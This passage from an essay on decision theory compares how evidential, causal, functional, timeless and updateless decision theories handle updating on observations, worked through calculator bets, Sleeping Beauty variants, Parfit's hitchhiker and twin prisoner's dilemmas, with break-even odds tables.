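The same post describes a case in which updating on a proof seems to cost an agent money. Early in its life, before it has heard of updatelessness, the agent proves that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. An evidential agent that accepts the proof burns the money because it regards doing so as conclusive evidence that it won't die soon, although burning the money does nothing to prevent death.

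An example with numbers that are not from the post shows the cost of burning the money. Suppose ten of a thousand such agents will die whatever they do, and each agent finds the proof exactly when its conclusion would be true given how the agent responds. If their policy is to burn the money, the 990 survivors find the proof and lose $9,900 in total. If their policy is to keep it, only the ten who are about to die find the proof, and no money is burned.

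Judged before the proof, then, keeping the money is the better policy, and a logically updateless agent would keep it. *Operationalizing FDT* considers this answer and several others. One is to accept the evidential reasoning and burn the money. Another is to reject the story, because an agent that never updates on observations would have trouble deducing such a conclusion unless burning the money really did affect its survival.

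#### The case for updating on computations

Some participants in these debates would rather update on every computation and accept the losses. Their main argument is that a logically updateless agent can regret learning something, or treat a fact as unknown after working it out, while an agent that updates on its computations never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. This matters when agents deal with one another, because each might otherwise rush to commit itself before working out what the others would do.

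They also doubt that payments will often depend on digits of π. An agent that expected such a case could commit in advance to paying, or build a successor that would pay.

That reply is less convincing for the two-statement bet, which involves no predictor and only requires the copies to divide up the work. Before starting their proofs, the copies could still commit to refusing anything worse than even odds, since they all prefer that at that point. But an agent that first hears of the bet after proving Y1 cannot commit in advance, and if it updates on its proof and counts the provers of Y2 as linked, it will accept the bad odds.

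## Causal and logical counterfactuals in the same bet

An agent that accepts odds of 9,801 to 1 raises the probability of X when it sees the display, and also credits its own decision with the winnings of every copy that makes the same decision. The table gives the break-even odds in a very large population when the agent does both of these things, only one, or neither. The only bet available is on X, so copies that see "false" don't bet.

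| | X at 99% after the reading | X left at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent counts only its own bet | 99 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Agent counts the bets of all copies with its reading | 9,801 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

Each figure is 99 raised to the number of times the agent uses the reading, whether for the probability of X or for the number of bettors.

The agent in the top right cell does neither. An example is a causal decision theorist who forms beliefs with the minimal reference class. This agent will not risk $2 to win $1 on the word of a calculator that is right 99 times in 100. It takes no bad bets, but it misses good ones. At odds of 50 to 1, it gives up the 24.5 cents per copy that a policy of betting on "true" would earn. (A prior-weighted agent with no copies is different, and still breaks even at 99 to 1.)

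So neither the update nor the evidential sum causes the problem alone. Christiano's repair gives the bottom right cell and Conitzer's gives the top left. The two repairs agree in this bet but disagree in others.

### Why a causal agent can update

An agent might count only its own bet because it is selfish. An impartial causal agent also counts only its own bet, because, like the causal Beauty, it treats the other bets as fixed whatever it chooses now. The other copies' money therefore cancels out of the comparison, which leaves an expected gain of 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × L.

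This also gives the best result ex ante. The expected total for a policy of accepting is

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01N × L = 0.5N × (0.99 − 0.01L).

Here 0.5N is the expected number of copies that read "true", and the bracket is the value each of them puts on its own bet. If every copy accepts exactly when the bracket is positive, the group does as well as it can.

Conitzer proves a general result of this kind in his companion paper on self-locating beliefs. If Beauty is a thirder and follows CDT, she maximises her ex ante expected payout in any "additive" game. A game is additive if what Beauty does at one waking doesn't change how often she wakes later or what she knows then, and if the difference an act makes to her total payout doesn't depend on what she does at her other wakings.

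In the proof, the ex ante total weights the payoff at each waking in proportion to the prior probability of the coin result that leads to it. When Beauty wakes, if she is a thirder, her credence that this is a particular waking is that same prior probability divided by a constant, which is the same for all the wakings she can't tell apart. Dividing every weight by the same constant doesn't change which act is best, so by choosing the best act at each waking, she also chooses the best policy.

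The calculator bet is additive if we replace wakings with copies, because no copy's bet affects another copy's display and each bet pays out separately. The theorem also covers the two-sided bet, because it treats each reading separately. Causal copies that read "false" accept bets against X at odds of up to 99 to 1, however closely their choices are linked to those of the copies that read "true".

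The theorem doesn't cover evidential thirders. The bet on tails in Sleeping Beauty is also an additive game, but they accept odds of 4 to 1 even though the best policy breaks even at 2 to 1.

The theorem also rules out many Dutch books against the causal thirder. It does so when she knows in advance which bets she will get, her betting doesn't affect her later situations or the outcomes of other bets, and she gets the same bet at any two wakings she can't tell apart. Together, the bets then form an additive game. A policy that guarantees a loss can't be the best one in such a game, because she could refuse every bet and lose nothing.

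### When one choice depends on another

CDT loses this guarantee when the value of one act depends on the others. Conitzer shows this with a game that has no coin toss, so there is no dispute about probability. Beauty wakes three times without remembering her other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times.

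Suppose Beauty is sure that she does the same thing at the other two wakings. If she presses Left at both, pressing Right now raises her payout from $200 to $300. If she presses Right at both, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. A causal Beauty therefore presses Right every time and gets $100. An evidential Beauty expects all three choices to match, so she presses Left every time and gets $200.

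Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads she plays this game, and on tails she gets $100 for each press of Left. A causal Beauty who is correctly 99% sure of heads still presses Right, which is worth $99 ex ante. If she were wrongly 99% sure of tails, she would press Left and earn $201 on average. The higher earnings don't make tails any more likely, so the credences that lead to the best policy aren't always the right ones. This supports DiGiovanni's complaint about testing beliefs by the bets they lead to.

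The payoffs in the coloured rooms aren't additive either, because the experimenter acts only on a unanimous yes. A causal copy in a green room that expects the others to say yes thinks its answer will decide the outcome. After updating, it expects to gain $5.60 and says yes, although the policy loses $20 on average. If it expects the others to say no, it also says no, because a yes would only trigger the penalty for conflicting answers.

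Both answers are ratifiable, meaning an agent that expects to give either one has no reason to switch. CDT allows both the good policy and the bad one here, while choosing by the prior rules out the bad one. This advantage of Christiano's repair doesn't appear in the calculator bet alone.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate an earlier theorem about games in which all the linked agents are exact copies. In these games, a policy is ratifiable for a causal thirder exactly when shifting a little probability towards any one act would not raise its ex ante value. The best policy passes this test, but so does a policy that is better only than its close neighbours.

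Suppose each copy in a green room says yes with probability q, independently of the others, and ignore the penalty. The policy is then worth 6q¹⁸ − 26q² dollars, which is $0 at q = 0 and −$20 at q = 1, with a minimum of about −$21.09 near q = 0.955. A group that always says yes would therefore have to pass through slightly worse policies to reach the much better policy of saying no. A causal agent considers only the first small step, which lowers the value.

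#### Causal agents that might be simulations

Cooper and colleagues are mainly interested in whether CDT can match the best ex ante policy in problems such as Newcomb's. The idea is that a predictor might forecast the agent's choice by simulating it, so the agent should consider whether it is the simulation. If it gives this a probability of one half, then taking one box has an advantage of

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

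because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. A causal agent with these beliefs takes one box.

They extend this idea to agents and predictors that depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth (differentiable), there are always self-locating beliefs under which the best ex ante policy is ratifiable. But bad policies can be ratifiable too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice and whose choices follow Dorothea's only loosely. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which gives her an average utility of about 2.19. Her worst policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, is also ratifiable and gives her about 1.68.

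The method fails when the dependence can jump. For example, a predictor might treat an agent certain to take one box quite differently from one that is 99.9% likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some such cases, the best policy isn't ratifiable under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest requirements. The theory must assign some credence to being an exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur. They also assume that linked agents randomise independently each time they act, and show that this assumption is necessary.

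Even where the method works, it may require strange beliefs. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. To cooperate for causal reasons, a twin must give some credence to being the other twin, even though she can see her own shoes. An agent who follows CDT can update in the ordinary way in the calculator bet, but in this dilemma she would have to ignore the colour of her shoes.

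*Operationalizing FDT* gives another reason to hesitate before adopting CDT just because it updates safely. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and offers each copy a green button. The agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press, but loses $1 for each copy that does. If all three press, the agent gains $997. A causal agent that expects the other copies not to press expects pressing to lose $1, so it doesn't press.

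Commenters on that post worked out what happens if the copies can randomise and the prize is only $5. The best policy is to press with probability of about 0.887, which earns $2.16 on average. If the other two copies follow this policy, a causal agent is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, so the policy is ratifiable. Never pressing is also ratifiable, and one commenter thought it was more robust.

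### The bet with logical counterfactuals

Some decision theorists want to keep EDT's advantages in cases involving exact copies of the agent, without treating every correlation as a reason to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose one such theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks what would follow if the function had a different output, supposing that the output changes in everything that runs the function.

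The paper uses its own calculator example to explain which things change together. Suppose a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays. If the display had shown a different answer, she would have written something different. A second calculator working out the same sum on the far side of the universe would also have shown the different answer, although neither calculator affects the other. But suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. FDT uses the first two kinds of link and ignores coincidences like the shared color.

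Now put an agent that reasons like this into the calculator bet, and let it update on its reading first. It is 99% sure of X. It then considers the output of its decision function for the input "true", and supposes that this output is "accept". Every copy with the reading runs the same function on the same input, so they all accept. X stays as it is, because no decision about a bet can affect a fact about quadratic residues. The agent values accepting at

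0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × L,

and breaks even at 9,801 to 1, as the evidential agent does. The evidential agent treats its choice as a sign of what the other copies do, while this agent treats its choice as settling what they do, but they count the same copies.

The mistake comes from combining updating with any rule that counts many agents' bets as results of one decision. A commenter on Christiano's post asked why EDT should be singled out if an updateful theory with logical counterfactuals goes wrong in the same way, and suggested that the case might count against updating in general. But CDT updates and bets correctly here, so updating alone isn't the problem.

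*Operationalizing FDT* reaches the same conclusion for the same reason, and says that FDT has the problem "by default". It calls an elegant solution within FDT only a remote possibility and doesn't offer one.

### What a logical intervention forgets

FDT might avoid the problem on its own, because it sometimes requires the agent to disregard things it has plainly observed, and the calculator's reading might be one of them.

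The standard case is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, she gains nothing by paying. But if she is someone who would refuse at that point, the driver will almost certainly have left her to die.

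*Operationalizing FDT* draws a dependency graph in which one node represents whether the hitchhiker's algorithm pays. The driver's prediction and the hitchhiker's arrival in the city both depend on this node, so her arrival is "downstream" of her decision even though it happens first. In CDT, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so an agent never observes it before choosing. In a logical graph like this one, an agent can already know downstream facts when she chooses, so a decision theory needs a rule for handling them.

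The post describes four options, which combine two choices. The agent can cut or keep the links that lead into the decision node, and it can forget or remember what it has observed downstream. If it cuts the links, supposing a different decision tells it nothing about the decision's sources. Besides the hitchhiker, the table covers the calculator bet and the case of the man in the year 2100 who receives a button only if the predictor's forecast of him matches the fate of humanity.

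| Option | Hitchhiker in the city | Man with the button | Calculator bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the links, remember downstream facts (EDT) | Refuses to pay | Presses | 9,801 to 1 |
| Cut the links, remember downstream facts | Refuses to pay | Presses | 9,801 to 1 |
| Keep the links, forget downstream facts | Pays | Doesn't press | 9,801 to 1 |
| Cut the links, forget downstream facts | Pays | Doesn't press | 9,801 to 1 |

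Forgetting helps the hitchhiker because it lets her consider again whether the driver would rescue her. It also helps the man with the button, who forgets that he has it because the predictor's decision to give it to him depended partly on what he would do. The probability that humanity is flourishing then returns to its prior value, and pressing the button can only cost him a dollar.

The calculator's reading is different because it depends on X and on whether the calculator is faulty. Neither depends on whether the agent bets, so the reading doesn't either and the agent remembers it. Cutting links doesn't help, because removing a link to a fact doesn't make the agent forget the fact. All four options leave the probability of X at 99% and count every copy with the reading.

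Whether an agent cuts the links does matter in other cases. In the earlier case with the proof that an agent will either die soon or burn $10, an agent that forgets will burn the money if it keeps the links but not if it cuts them. According to the post, an agent that keeps the links is also likely to be more willing to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. The post's best guess at FDT is to cut the links and forget. To deal with the double counting, it adds a separate rule against updating on any observation, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

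### Which formulas condition on the reading

The claim that FDT double counts by default seems to conflict with the theory's own formula. *Functional Decision Theory* writes the three theories in a common notation. Each tells the agent to choose the act a for which an expected value is highest:

- EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is utility, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is its graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and recalculates only what depends on that variable.

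The formulas for EDT and CDT both contain "OBS = x", so the agent conditions on its observation. The formula for FDT omits this condition and uses x only to specify the input for which the agent sets its decision function's output. If P is the prior, the probability of X stays at 50% in the calculator bet. Setting the output for "true" to "accept" makes 0.99N copies bet if X is true and 0.01N if it is false, so the agent breaks even at 99 to 1. This is Christiano's repair with a logical intervention in place of the evidential conditional.

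But the formula doesn't require P to be the prior. The paper allows an agent's model of the world to take many forms, including a probability distribution already updated on the agent's observations. With such a distribution in the FDT formula, X enters at 99% and the odds return to 9,801 to 1. However, the paper contrasts FDT with CDT by saying that FDT responds to an observation by changing which variable it sets, so P is probably meant to be the prior. *Operationalizing FDT* starts instead from an agent that knows what it has seen and forgets only what is downstream. Both works call their procedure FDT, but the procedures give different odds.

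An earlier theory, set out in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), does condition on the display. It represents the agent as a computational process that may be correlated with others. Two online expositions, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, give the same formula for it. The agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the outcome would follow if "this computation" yielded a certain act, given the "rest of universe", which includes the display. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* adds that the agent should treat its choice as fixing the result of the computation in all its instantiations, including the other copies. A timeless agent that reads "true" therefore accepts odds of 9,801 to 1.

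The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on these theories, later said that timeless decision theory "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". MIRI describes FDT as the successor to that theory and a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. In Dai's 2009 proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent takes its observation as an input, considers each output it might give, and estimates how the world's programs would run in each case. Dai notes that the theory has no explicit step for Bayesian updating.

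| Theory | What the agent does with the reading | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Conditions on it, and counts its own bet | 99 to 1 |
| EDT | Conditions on it, and counts the linked copies | 9,801 to 1 |
| Timeless decision theory | Conditions on it, and counts the copies that run its computation | 9,801 to 1 |
| FDT, with P as the prior | Uses it to pick out which output to set | 99 to 1 |
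| FDT, with P already updated | Conditions on it, then uses it to pick out which output to set | 9,801 to 1 |
| Updateless decision theory | Uses it as the input for which it chooses an output | 99 to 1 |

The difference also affects one of the paper's arguments for FDT. *Functional Decision Theory* objects that an evidential agent would sometimes pay to wear a blindfold because it expects new information to make it choose badly, and claims that a functional decision theorist never would. The claim about functional decision theorists holds in the calculator bet if P is the prior. With an updated P, the copies know in advance that they will accept Christiano's bet if they read "true", so each would pay up to about $4.50 to keep its display covered if that meant not betting.

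### Which copies run the same computation

So far, an updating agent with logical counterfactuals has matched an updating evidential agent in the one-sided bet. The two approaches can disagree when the agents involved are similar but not identical, or have different evidence.

In the FDT formula, the observation x is part of the name of the variable that the agent sets, so the outputs for "true" and "false" are separate variables. Setting one doesn't change the other unless the graph G connects them. Without that connection, a copy that reads "true" takes the choices of the copies that read "false" as fixed. An evidential agent that finds the two positions symmetric treats the choices of both groups as correlated with its own.

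| Bet | Updating EDT, symmetric agents linked | Updating logical theory, outputs unconnected | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided calculator bet | 9,801 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Two-sided calculator bet | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| White and Black's Monday bet | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Bet on two statements after one proof | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Neither of the updating theories does better in every case. The logical theory avoids Conitzer's Dutch book because White doesn't treat her choice as settling Black's, but it fails in the two-sided calculator bet for the same reason.

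Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy, with an act for every possible observation. But an agent that updates on its observation before choosing a policy can still lose money. Suppose the odds in the two-sided bet are 1,000 to 1. A copy that reads "true" is 99% sure that the copies that read "false" would lose, so it prefers that its own group bet and the other group stay out. A copy that reads "false" prefers the reverse. Each copy follows its own part of the policy it prefers, so all thousand copies bet and together lose $9,010.

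Whether G should connect the two outputs is an open question. *Functional Decision Theory* takes the graph as given and calls deriving it perhaps the largest problem the theory faces. Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full account of FDT needs non-trivial logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity. The counterfactuals are hard because a function has only one possible output for a given input. MIRI compares supposing a different output to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in {1, 2, 3}.

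Similarity matters because few agents outside thought experiments are exact copies of each other. EDT counts near copies, since a choice can be strong evidence of another agent's choice even if the two reason in slightly different ways. A logical intervention changes the output of one particular computation, and a near copy may run a different one. Sylvester Kollin has argued that logical theories may therefore fail to count agents that EDT counts.

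In a large enough universe, leaving out near copies does not change the break-even odds of the calculator bet. Suppose only one copy in a million runs exactly the agent's computation. That still leaves a great many exact copies, and the winning and losing groups shrink by the same factor, so the odds stay at 9,801 to 1. As before, they fall only when few exact copies remain, and reach 99 to 1 when there are none besides the agent.

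The twenty people with marbles are a more realistic case. Suppose each person with a green marble makes a separate bet that the bucket is mostly green. An updating evidential agent that thinks the others will choose as it does accepts odds of 81 to 1. No two human brains run exactly the same program, so an updating logical agent might count only its own bet and accept 9 to 1. Those are the right odds, but the agent would reach them only because the others happened to differ from it.

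It can also be unclear whether two agents run the same computation. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If people in the foreign country read the sign as we do, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret the outputs.

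The same point applies to a version of the bet with two agents. Each has a calculator with an independent 1% chance of error, and they decide by the same steps, except that one internally represents "accept" by the symbol the other uses for "decline". An updating logical agent breaks even at 195 to 1 if the two count as running one computation in two notations, and at 99 to 1 if they count as running two computations. It seems wrong that a question about notation should nearly double the risk an agent will take.

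*Operationalizing FDT* suggests treating two logical facts as connected when their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving one helps to prove the other. This might avoid such a sharp line. By this test, the outputs of two nearly identical programs are closely connected, and a change of notation hardly matters. X and the agent's decision are unconnected, because knowing whether 139926 is a quadratic residue doesn't help to work out how a program will respond to the word "true". A reader objected that a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove, so the test seems unable to detect facts that tend to exclude each other.

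EDT already allows for degrees of linkage between the agents' choices. If one agent's acceptance raises the probability that the other accepts by c, given that both read "true", an updating evidential agent breaks even at 99 × (1 + 0.99c) / (1 + 0.01c) to 1. The break-even odds rise smoothly, without the sudden jump, from 99 when there is no link to about 147 when c is one half and 195 when the link is perfect. They are still too long whenever there is any link.

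If the agent weighs outcomes by its prior, the link multiplies the possible gains and losses by the same factor of 1 + c, so the agent breaks even at 99 to 1 without having to decide whether the other agent runs the same computation.
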